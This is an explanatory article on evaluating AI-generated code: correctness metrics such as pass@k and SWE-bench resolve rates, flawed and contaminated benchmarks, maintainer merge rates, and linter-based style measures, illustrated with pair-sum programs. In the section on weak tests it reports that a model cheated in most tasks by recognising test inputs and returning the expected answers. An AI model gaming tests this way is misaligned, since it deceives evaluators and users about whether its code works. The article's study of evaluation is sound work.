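# Measuring the quality of AI-generated code: correctness, coding style, speed, memory use and conciseness

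## Five ways to measure one program

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a program from a description in ordinary language. The program may give correct answers but run slowly, use a lot of memory, be longer than necessary, or be written in a very different style from the rest of the project. Researchers therefore score generated code separately on several properties, called quality dimensions.

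Correctness is whether the program does what the task requires. Convention adherence is how closely the code follows a style guide or the existing style of its project. Runtime efficiency is how little time or processor work a correct program needs, and memory use is how much memory it takes up while it runs. Conciseness is the absence of code that one could remove without losing behaviour or clarity.

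### How an evaluation runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure. In the simplest benchmarks, each task is a few sentences of English and the name of a function to write. In larger ones, it is a bug report and an entire code repository. The evaluator sends the task to the model and samples one or more programs. The model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program one time and a broken one the next. Evaluators therefore often report correctness as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests.

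Next, the evaluator runs each program on tests. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. The task description may include a few tests, but the evaluator grades the program on hidden ones, which the model does not see while writing the code. During the same runs, the evaluator can record time and memory use. Running time varies between machines, so studies often divide it by the time of a reference solution to the same task, usually written by a human expert.

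Measuring conciseness and adherence to coding conventions doesn't require running the program. A linter, such as Pylint or Ruff, reads the source code and reports rule violations, and simpler tools count lines or branches. People or a second language model can also read and judge the code. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and concluded that all of these methods can go wrong in documented ways. Kadam recommends having people review a sample, mainly to check the automatic measures.

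An older shortcut is to compare the text of the generated program with that of the reference solution, without running the program. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known form, BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Two programs can do the same job with entirely different variable names, which lowers their BLEU score. A later variant, CodeBLEU, also compares the programs' syntax and data flow, and it agrees better with programmers' ratings. Similarity to the reference is still a poor measure of correctness, as the worked example below shows.

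### Where the dimensions come from

People have been splitting software quality into parts for about fifty years. In 1976 Boehm, Brown and Lipow, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Quality*, set out a scheme based on Fortran programs at the American contractor TRW. They began with eleven characteristics and ended with a tree, in which broad qualities such as maintainability depend on more primitive ones such as consistency and conciseness. They produced 151 candidate metrics, but easily found counterexamples to nearly every simple formula. Average module size, for example, is an unreliable sign of good structure. A product with two 100-statement control routines and 98 five-statement library routines averages 6.9 statements per module, and one with ten of each averages about 52, though both are well structured.

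*Factors in Software Quality* (McCall, Richards and Walters, 1977), produced at General Electric for the US Air Force, sets out a similar scheme of eleven factors with measurable criteria under them. Together, this scheme and Boehm's already contain all five measures. McCall and colleagues split efficiency into execution efficiency (minimum processing time) and storage efficiency (minimum storage during operation). Boehm and colleagues treated uniform adherence to coding standards as part of consistency.

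Both groups also listed conciseness separately, but they defined it differently. McCall and colleagues meant implementing a function with the minimum amount of code. Boehm and colleagues meant code without excessive information, which rules out both repeating the same sequence in many places and splitting a program into too many fragments. The Boehm definition is more useful, because a minimum-code rule rewards any trick that saves a line.

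Reviews of generated code now tend to start from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for describing the quality of software and related products. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine characteristics. Functional suitability, performance efficiency and maintainability bear on the five measures here. The other six are security, safety, reliability, flexibility, compatibility and interaction capability. Each characteristic has subcharacteristics, and three of the five measures match one fairly closely. Correctness matches functional correctness, a part of functional suitability. Runtime matches time behaviour and memory use matches resource utilization, both parts of performance efficiency.

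ISO/IEC defines time behaviour and resource utilization as meeting stated requirements, so a slow program is good enough if nobody needs it to be faster. Benchmarks for generated code usually set no such requirements and instead compare each program with a reference solution or with other people's submissions.

ISO/IEC 25010 has no separate entry for convention adherence. The closest characteristic is maintainability, which is how effectively and efficiently maintainers can modify a product, and Kadam includes naming and idiomatic style there. The standard has no characteristic or subcharacteristic for conciseness either. The closest thing in *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' full and unchanged reprint, is an annex that gives "number of lines of code" as an example of a property inherent in software. The entry on functional appropriateness mentions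 excluding unnecessary steps, but these are steps for completing a user's task, not lines of source code. Under the standard, conciseness therefore counts only so far as it helps somebody maintain the code, and whether it does is an empirical question.

The annex also separates internal measures, which come from inspecting static properties such as source text, from external ones, which come from running the software. Conciseness and adherence to coding conventions are internal. Correctness, runtime and memory use are external, at least as evaluators of generated code usually measure them, so their results depend on the inputs the evaluator chose and, for runtime and memory use, on the machine.

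Researchers study some qualities more than others. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) sorted 109 papers by quality characteristic, excluding correctness. Security accounted for 33.6%, performance efficiency 23.3%, maintainability 17.2% and readability 12.9%, but practitioners in the paper's two industry workshops cared most about maintainability and readability. Kadam found that, correctness aside, only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve, so most of this literature cannot show whether improving one quality made another worse.

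### One task, four programs

The five measures can rank programs for the same task very differently. Suppose the task is to check whether a list `a` of n integers has two different positions whose values sum to `k`. Here are four Python programs for it.

```python
def nested_loops(a, k):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(a)):
            if a[i] + a[j] == k:
                return True
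    return False

def running_set(a, k):
    seen = set()
    for x in a:
        if k - x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False

def slice_search(a, k):
    return any(k-x in a[:i] for i,x in enumerate(a))

def whole_set(a, k):
    s=set(a); return any(k-x in s for x in a)
```

`nested_loops` tries every pair. `running_set` goes through the list once, stores the values it has passed in a set, and checks whether the current value's partner is among them. `slice_search` does the same check without a set, by copying the part of the list before each position and searching the copy. `whole_set` puts the entire list into a set and looks for each value's partner in it.

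The table scores all four. The time and memory columns assume the worst case, n = 10,000 distinct values with no matching pair. Memory sizes are approximate and are for the standard 64-bit Python interpreter. The convention column uses PEP 8, Python's official style guide, as a linter would apply it.

| Program | Correctness | Convention adherence | Work | Extra memory | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
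| `nested_loops` | Always right | Clean | 49,995,000 pair checks | Almost none | 6 |
| `running_set` | Always right | Clean | 10,000 set lookups | A set, about 524 KB | 7 |
| `slice_search` | Always right | No space after a comma | 49,995,000 comparisons, plus copying | One copy at a time, up to 80 KB | 2 |
| `whole_set` | Wrong on some inputs | Two statements on one line, missing spaces | 10,000 set lookups | A set, about 524 KB | 2 |

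`whole_set` fails on the list [3] with k = 6. It computes 6 − 3 = 3, finds 3 in the set and returns True, having used the same position twice. The mistake is easy to miss because it appears only when k/2 occurs exactly once in the list and no other pair sums to k. It never appears when k is odd, since k/2 is then not an integer, so the program would pass any hidden test suite with only odd targets. Text comparison would do no better, because `whole_set` looks much more like the correct `slice_search` than either of the longer correct programs does.

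The speed gap comes from the number of steps each function takes. Ten thousand positions make 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, and `nested_loops` has to check all of them to rule out a match. `running_set` needs only 10,000 lookups, and a set lookup takes roughly the same time on average however large the set is. `nested_loops` therefore takes about 5,000 times as many steps. The difference in running time is smaller because one lookup takes longer than one addition and comparison.

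Step counts can also be a poor guide to speed. `slice_search` makes as many comparisons as `nested_loops` and also copies 49,995,000 list entries, but it would probably finish sooner because its inner search runs inside the interpreter's compiled code. The input matters too. For a list of ten numbers, the difference between 45 checks and ten lookups would be too small to notice. If the first two numbers in a long list sum to k, `nested_loops` stops after one check, while `whole_set` has already put all 10,000 values into its set.

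The convention faults are superficial by comparison. An automatic formatter fixes them without changing the algorithm, though it adds one line to `whole_set`. Line counts need more careful interpretation. `running_set` is perfectly concise by the Boehm definition, because deleting any of its seven lines changes its behaviour. But it is also the longest of the four programs, so a line count alone ranks it last, behind a program that gives wrong answers.

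### Distinct, correlated and in trade-off

Claims about how these measures relate come in three strengths, and arguments about code quality often slide from one to another.

Two measures are *distinct in concept* if even one program can score high on one and low on the other. `slice_search` is correct but slow, so correctness and speed are distinct. `running_set` is fast but uses a lot of memory, so speed and low memory use are also distinct.

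Two measures are *correlated* if they tend to rise together across programs or across models. Distinct measures can be closely correlated, and how closely may depend on whether one compares many programs from a single model or the averages of many models. When Kadam tested thirteen current models, maintainability rose with the models' general capability, but efficiency did not. The earlier *Analyzing LLM-Generated Code According to Four ISO/IEC 5055:2021 Categories* (2025) compared Python code from nine models and found GPT-4-Turbo ahead on reliability, performance efficiency and security, and Gemini ahead on maintainability. It used nine algorithms and static analysis tools, which don't measure running time, so its efficiency ranking is weak evidence about speed.

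Two measures are in *trade-off* if improving one causes the other to get worse, so testing for a trade-off requires changing the program. Replacing `nested_loops` with `running_set` greatly reduces the work but increases extra memory from almost nothing to half a megabyte. That trade-off holds between those two programs, but the task itself doesn't require it. Sorting the list in place and searching from both ends takes about 130,000 comparisons for the sort, up to 9,999 further steps and at most about 40 KB of scratch space, though it also reorders the caller's list, which the caller may not want. A repair also doesn't have to make every other measure worse. Replacing `whole_set` with `running_set` fixes the wrong answers and keeps the speed, and the only drawback is five extra lines.

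Two measures can rise together across models and still trade off within each model. Stronger models might write clearer and faster code than weaker ones, even if asking any given model for faster code makes its code less clear. A table of model averages cannot rule out such a trade-off.

Boehm and colleagues describe two early experiments with human programmers. In one, Gerald Weinberg gave several groups the same assignment with different goals: development speed, number of statements, memory used, clarity of the output or clarity of the program. On each measure, the group given that goal did best. In the other, two programmers independently wrote programs of about 400 Fortran statements to the same specification. A "hotshot" aimed for efficiency and a careful programmer aimed for simplicity. Over the same 1,000 test runs, the hotshot's program produced ten times as many errors as the careful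 programmer's.

The second result compares two programmers chosen for their opposite temperaments. Because both the goal and the person differed, it doesn't prove that pursuing speed reduces correctness. Weinberg's result is better evidence that a programmer's goals affect how a program scores, though it doesn't show how far scores fell on the neglected measures. Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because the experimenter can keep the same model and change only the instruction.

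## Correctness: what passing tests shows

A program is correct if it meets its specification on every input the specification allows. A test suite checks only some of those inputs. The pair-sum task above allows lists of any length, so no suite could cover every input, and a suite with carelessly chosen inputs would miss the bug in `whole_set`. Passing a suite is evidence of correctness, but how strong that evidence is depends on the tests.

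Test results can also mislead when the specification is incomplete. A bug report often doesn't say exactly what the fix should do, so tests that accept only one behavior can reject another reasonable fix.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for a wrong program that passes grading and "false negative" for a correct one that fails. False positives come mostly from tests that check too little, and false negatives from tests that check for something the task didn't require. A test suite can have both faults, so its pass rate may be too high or too low, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

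### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for a task, the evaluator draws n programs from the model and counts the c that pass. The obvious next step is to treat c/n as the chance that a single program passes and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For k above 1, that estimate is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Kadam traces to the 2021 paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark, instead counts groups of k programs:

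pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of groups with no passing program.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass. For k = 1, 7 of the 10 programs fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.832.

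The group-counting estimator is unbiased because any group of k programs is a sample of k independent draws, so the probability that it contains a passing program is the one the evaluator wants to estimate. Averaging over all the groups reduces the noise without changing the expected value. The evaluator needs at least k programs per task. If fewer than k of them fail, every group contains a passing program and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

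A pass@5 of 0.917 means that about 92% of the time, at least one of five generated programs passes the tests. Outside a benchmark, the user has to pick out the working program without hidden tests. Pass@1 is closer to what a user gets from asking once.

Some leaderboards, including one for coding agents by Snorkel AI (2026), also report pass^k, the probability that all k programs pass. In the example above, pass@3 is 0.708 and pass^3 is 0.008.

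Using more than one value of k helps to distinguish models that have the same score at a single k. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.30. The first always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@5 is also 0.30. The second solves every task in three tries out of ten, so its pass@5 is about 0.917. The second model is unreliable, but it would be far more useful than the first if there were a good way to choose among its programs.

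### The resolve rate

In HumanEval, the model writes 164 short Python functions from scratch. In a real project, it has to change existing code without breaking the rest. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this with resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each issue comes with the pull request that resolved it, a code change that a contributor proposed and the maintainers merged. The model receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, and writes a patch.

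Two sets of tests then decide the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The second set, regression tests, passes on the old code and must still pass after the patch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, calls the two sets Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass tests.

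A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both sets, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as an empty patch. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

### Tests that check too little or too much

In the best-known demonstration of weak tests, EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests by a factor of 80. According to Kadam, this lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9% and changed the ranking of models. The original tests had missed mistakes in the same programs, and had missed more for some models than for others.

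Weak tests also allow cheating. A program can recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the general problem. Kadam reports that GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on a benchmark built to detect this. Hiding the tests removes the easiest way to cheat, but a hidden suite with poor coverage will still accept an incomplete solution.

Tests can be too strict as well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI put together in 2024 after having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in the set that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

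The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced a particular implementation. In one task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a working solution gives its function any other name, the tests fail with an import error before checking what the solution does.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One pull request in the SymPy mathematics library fixed three issues in a single function. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model can follow the description exactly and still fail.

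The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which is where one would expect to find broken tests. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI had more confidence in the benchmark, partly because the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes the maintainers had merged, and estimated that 5–10% of its tasks were flawed. But although a merged fix shows that the reference solution was good, the tests may still reject other good solutions, so OpenAI's direct inspection is the better evidence here.

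### Saturation and contamination

If 82 of the 500 tasks reject correct solutions, a model that solves every task properly but doesn't know the expected details should score about 84%. According to Kadam, by September 1, 2026 the leading system had reached 97.00% and the third-placed model 96.20%, a difference of four tasks. A benchmark with scores this close to the maximum is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

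A score of 97.00% means 15 failures, so the leading system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Good guesses might explain some of those passes, since a model can sometimes infer a likely function name from the surrounding code. Another explanation is contamination, meaning the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data.

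OpenAI found direct evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. These results show that the models were trained on some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. There may be no good way to measure that without retraining a model on data that excludes the benchmark.

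OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but the new benchmark soon had similar problems. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated pipeline with a final human check marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken and a group of engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

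The two estimates are compatible, because OpenAI's "broken" also covers tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Because some faults raise a SWE-bench Pro score and others lower it, nobody can correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid these problems by using tasks that no model can have seen, such as problems from programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs (the dates their training data ends). This works only while somebody keeps adding new contests. The latest version of LiveCodeBench, which uses this approach, stops at April 2025, so Kadam used contests that the site Codeforces held after July 1, 2026.

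Another approach is to write tasks from scratch. DeepSWE, by the company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Epoch AI says the solutions were never added to the public repositories, and that a hand-written program grades each task by observable behaviour without requiring a specific implementation. The grading seems much more reliable than SWE-bench Pro's. Kadam reports that an independent judge disputed the results of 1.4% of DeepSWE runs and 32.4% of SWE-bench Pro runs.

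The gap between the models' scores depends heavily on the benchmark. The table gives Kadam's pass@1 scores, in per cent, for four models on HumanEval+ (the EvalPlus version of HumanEval), the recent contests and DeepSWE.

| Model | HumanEval+ | Contests after July 1, 2026 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.40 | 69.82 | 75.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.06 | 27.68 | 15.53 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.16 | 22.99 | 10.17 |
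| gpt-oss-120b | 81.27 | 21.94 | 17.96 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B are practically tied on HumanEval+, but 42 points apart on the contests and 60 points apart on DeepSWE. Contamination is one possible reason the gaps are larger on the new tasks. Those tasks are also much harder, and models of different ability can get similar scores on an easy test even if it wasn't in their training data.

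The top scores on DeepSWE are already close together. Kadam measured GPT-6.1 Sol at 76.59%, Gemini 4 Argon at 76.38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 75.17%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. With 113 tasks, each task is worth almost a percentage point, so none of these gaps is good evidence that one model is better than another. The tasks have also been public since July 2026, and later models may train on them.

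### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even a perfect test suite checks only how code behaves, while maintainers also care about how it is written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks without being told who or what had written each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

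For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that valid work had failed the tests for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found problems with the tests much more often. The difference may partly reflect the samples, since METR's was small and not random, and OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing.

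Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

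The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's unclear from the data whether its larger gap reflects higher project standards or just a stricter maintainer.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The 24-point gap is therefore partly about correctness, because patches rejected for the first two reasons were false positives in the tests.

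The mix also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on code quality.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the merge rates are probably out of date for the models of late 2026.

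Merge rates may also have been improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but that result depends on which models one includes. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly. The evidence for a large gap is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about whether it is growing.

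### Correctness as a condition for the other measures

Apart from correctness, most of the five scores mean very little for a program that doesn't work. For example, a solution to the pair-sum task that consists only of `return True` is faster than all four programs in the earlier table, uses almost no memory, has one line in its body and breaks no style rule. An empty program would score just as well. In one experiment that Kadam cites, effectively empty output received a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on code length and complexity, and had no detectable design flaws.

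The need for correctness is clearest when measuring speed, because comparing a program's running time with that of a reference solution makes sense only if both do the same job. Efficiency benchmarks usually give no credit to programs that fail the tests. Style and length can matter even in a program that fails, since a nearly correct program may be worth repairing, and then its readability matters. But a technique that improves style by breaking programs hasn't improved the code, which is why Kadam treats correctness as a control rather than another target.

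Kadam recommends reporting quality scores twice, once for all outputs and once for correct outputs only. The first score includes failures that somebody will have to read and fix, while the second covers only the code that people might use. If a technique improves the first score but not the second, it may just be producing more short, broken programs.

Kadam reports maintainability scores only for all outputs together, passing and failing, and acknowledges this limitation. It affects the finding that maintainability rises with model capability, because weaker models write more failing programs and nobody has checked whether those programs raise or lower these models' scores.

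Scoring only correct outputs can favour weaker models, because each model is judged only on the tasks it solved, and a weak model mostly solves easy ones. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Model A solves only the easy tasks, in 10 lines each. Model B solves the easy tasks in 9 lines each and the hard ones in 30. A's correct programs average 10 lines and B's average 17.4, so A looks much more concise, although B wrote shorter code on every task that both solved. The same can happen with running time, memory use and style violations.

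Evaluators usually fix this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solve. In the example, that leaves the 60 easy tasks, where B correctly ranks as more concise, at 9 lines to 10. Evaluators can still report each model's correctness on the full benchmark, so B also gets credit for the 40 hard tasks.

The drawback is that the shared set can be small. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the top three models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) each succeeded on 33 tasks. Between them they succeeded on 55 different tasks, but they had only 13 successes in common. Comparing their running times on those 13 tasks would leave out 20 of each model's 33 successes, and one unusually slow program could decide the result. Adding a fourth model would either shrink the shared set or leave it unchanged.

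Comparing two models at a time keeps more tasks, but each pair then has its own set, so the results don't combine into a single ranking. Generating several programs per task also keeps more of them, because a model needs only one passing program for the task to count. Even with both changes, the tasks every model can solve tend to be the easy ones. If only the strongest model solves a hard task, the evaluator has no other model's code to compare with and has to use a human reference solution.

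## Adherence to coding conventions

Adherence to conventions is different from readability (how easily a person can follow the code) and maintainability. Good conventions help with both, but code that follows every naming and layout rule can still be hard to read, and breaking a rule doesn't necessarily make code unclear. Here are two more solutions to the pair-sum task, both correct.

```python
def f(a, k):
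    b = {}
    for c in a:
        b[c] = b.get(c, 0) + 1
    return any(b.get(k - c, 0) > (c + c == k) for c in b)

def hasPairWithSum(numbers, target):
    seenNumbers = set()
    for number in numbers:
        if target - number in seenNumbers:
            return True
        seenNumbers.add(number)
    return False
```

`f` follows PEP 8's rules for layout and naming, but its last line compares a count with a Boolean, which Python treats as 1 or 0. A value equal to half of `k` therefore has to appear at least twice in the list, while any other value needs only one partner. Most readers would need a while to work that out, and the one-letter names make it harder.

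`hasPairWithSum` is the earlier `running_set` with more descriptive names. The function and its set, `seenNumbers`, both have names in camel case instead of PEP 8's snake case (`seen_numbers`). Camel case is normal in JavaScript.

Code can also be conventional and readable but hard to maintain. If ten files each contain a copy of a tax rate, a programmer can easily read any one of them but must find all ten to change the rate.

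### Published guides, instructions and habits

An evaluator can judge code against a published guide, an instruction, or a project's unwritten conventions. PEP 8, for example, is a published guide for Python code in general, and a linter can check most of its layout rules and many of its naming rules.

An instruction applies to one task or one project, and may be in the prompt or in a file that the repository keeps for contributors. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified and had a language model turn each rule into a small checking program. Only 12 of the 823 closely resemble a rule in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change), and Flask forbids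 one. In one run, an agent's patch for Django passed every test but used `assertTrue` to check a true-or-false value. Django's guide calls for `assertIs` instead, a rule that PEP 8 doesn't have.

Unwritten conventions are the hardest to measure because the evaluator has to infer them from existing code or past reviews. Dang and colleagues list two benchmarks that take rules from code-review history, SWE-Gate with 303 rules and SWE-SHIELD with 1,787. SWE-Gate checks the rules with programs, while SWE-SHIELD uses a language model to judge them. Review history is incomplete because reviewers mostly comment on a convention when somebody breaks it, so one that every contributor follows may never come up.

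### How linters count

A linter reports one finding for each place where a program breaks one of its rules. Pylint sorts its findings into four main categories: convention (style violations), refactor (signs of needlessly complex structure), warning (questionable usage) and error (definite mistakes that may crash the program). A plain total weights all findings equally, so a missing description counts as much as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The total also depends on the linter's settings, because a limit of 79 characters per line flags more lines than a limit of 88.

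Longer programs have more places to break a rule, so the total partly measures length. The usual correction is to divide by SLOC, the number of source lines without blanks and comments:

findings per 100 SLOC = 100 × total findings / total SLOC

This correction can mislead in the opposite direction, because some findings occur only once per file or function. With its default settings, Pylint reports two missing docstrings (short descriptions in the code) for a 7-line file that contains only `running_set`, one for the file and one for the function. That is 28.6 findings per 100 lines. A file with ten similar functions has 11 findings in 70 lines, or 15.7 per 100, although the style is the same.

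The density of findings also depends on how one combines programs. Suppose one program has 5 findings in 10 lines and another has 9 in 90. Pooling them gives 14 findings per 100 lines, while averaging their separate densities of 50 and 10 gives 30, because pooling gives longer programs more influence.

### Linter findings in code from 73 models

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench's contest problems. For each model and problem, they used the first of the ten programs in the benchmark's archive. They ran Pylint on each program, along with Radon, which measures size and complexity, and SonarQube, which reports maintainability, reliability and security issues. They then repeated the analysis on only the programs that passed the tests, and pooled those programs to calculate findings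 per 100 source lines of code (SLOC).

For most models, the majority of Pylint's findings were about conventions. On the hard tasks that Qwen3-235B-A22B solved, 11.25 of the 13.87 findings per program were about conventions. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B was an exception, as 44.12 of its 59.42 findings were warnings. Errors were rare for most models. Security findings were also rare, as one would expect from short contest programs that don't handle passwords or databases.

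Some of the convention violations come from the code the model is given. LiveCodeBench takes some of its problems from LeetCode, whose starter code usually gives the method a camel-case name, and Pylint counts that name as a violation.

The table shows five of the ten models that Huang and colleagues report in detail. It covers only correct programs for hard tasks.

| Model | Findings per program | SLOC per program | Findings per 100 SLOC |
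|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 9.71 | 35.90 | 27.04 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 12.36 | 27.28 | 45.31 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 13.87 | 41.05 | 33.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.96 | 38.72 | 41.22 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 59.42 | 46.68 | 127.28 |

Claude Opus 4 had fewer findings per program than Qwen3 but more per 100 lines, because its programs were a third shorter. The total number of findings is arguably the fairer measure for two solutions to the same task, since adding ten tidy but useless lines to a program lowers its findings per 100 lines without improving it. However, each model's averages cover only the tasks it solved, so neither measure compares the models on equal terms. The o3 and Nemotron results are easier to interpret because o3 has the lowest figure in the table on both measures and Nemotron has by far the highest.

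Task difficulty has a similar effect. Qwen3's correct programs averaged 5.19 findings on easy tasks and 13.87 on hard ones, but their length rose faster, from 11.36 to 41.05 SLOC, so the density fell from 45.68 to 33.78 findings per 100 SLOC. The higher count therefore doesn't establish a decline in quality, but the lower density isn't good evidence of tidier code either, since findings reported once per file would cause some of the fall as programs get longer.

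Models also differed in habits that a count of violations doesn't measure, such as how much they commented their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 17.30 comment lines per correct program on hard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 0.03.

Programs that passed the tests were longer on average than those that failed, with somewhat more comments and blank lines. They also had fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Among Pylint's categories, convention findings differed most clearly between passing and failing programs. Models that passed more tests tended to write longer code with more convention and refactor findings, but generally fewer errors.

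For eight of the ten models reported in detail, correct programs for hard tasks had fewer source lines of code (SLOC) on average than all of the model's programs for those tasks, so its failed programs must have been longer on average. Qwen3, for example, averaged 41.05 SLOC when correct and 43.87 overall. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failing programs are short because they are incomplete, but this can't explain the failures of most of the strongest models. The full data show the opposite pattern, which may come from weaker models if they fail more often and write shorter code.

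The researchers repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models and found a different pattern. More accurate models had fewer findings, especially warnings and errors, and were less likely to write much longer code. This may be because HumanEval's functions are so short that a correct answer rarely needs much extra structure. The claim that better models write cleaner code therefore holds fairly well on HumanEval but much less consistently on LiveCodeBench. The models in the study's main tables date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date.

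### Style on request

A linter run like this one measures the style a model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. Other benchmarks specify a style in the prompt and check whether the model follows it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, RACE, in *Beyond Correctness*. They asked 28 models to write code that met requirements such as camel-case names, lines of at most 60 characters or a comment for each function. In the hardest test, they combined two to five requirements on naming, length, comments, number of functions and efficiency. Compliance fell with each added requirement, and almost every model scored close to zero with all five. A program also had to be correct to score, so these results reflect wrong answers and missed efficiency targets as well as poor style.

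In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored style separately from correctness. They wrote 30 instructions, many of them based on rules in the Ruff linter, such as a maximum number of branches per function. A program checks whether the code follows each instruction and returns pass or fail. They added five instructions to every task in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which covers everyday programming, and tested 31 models.

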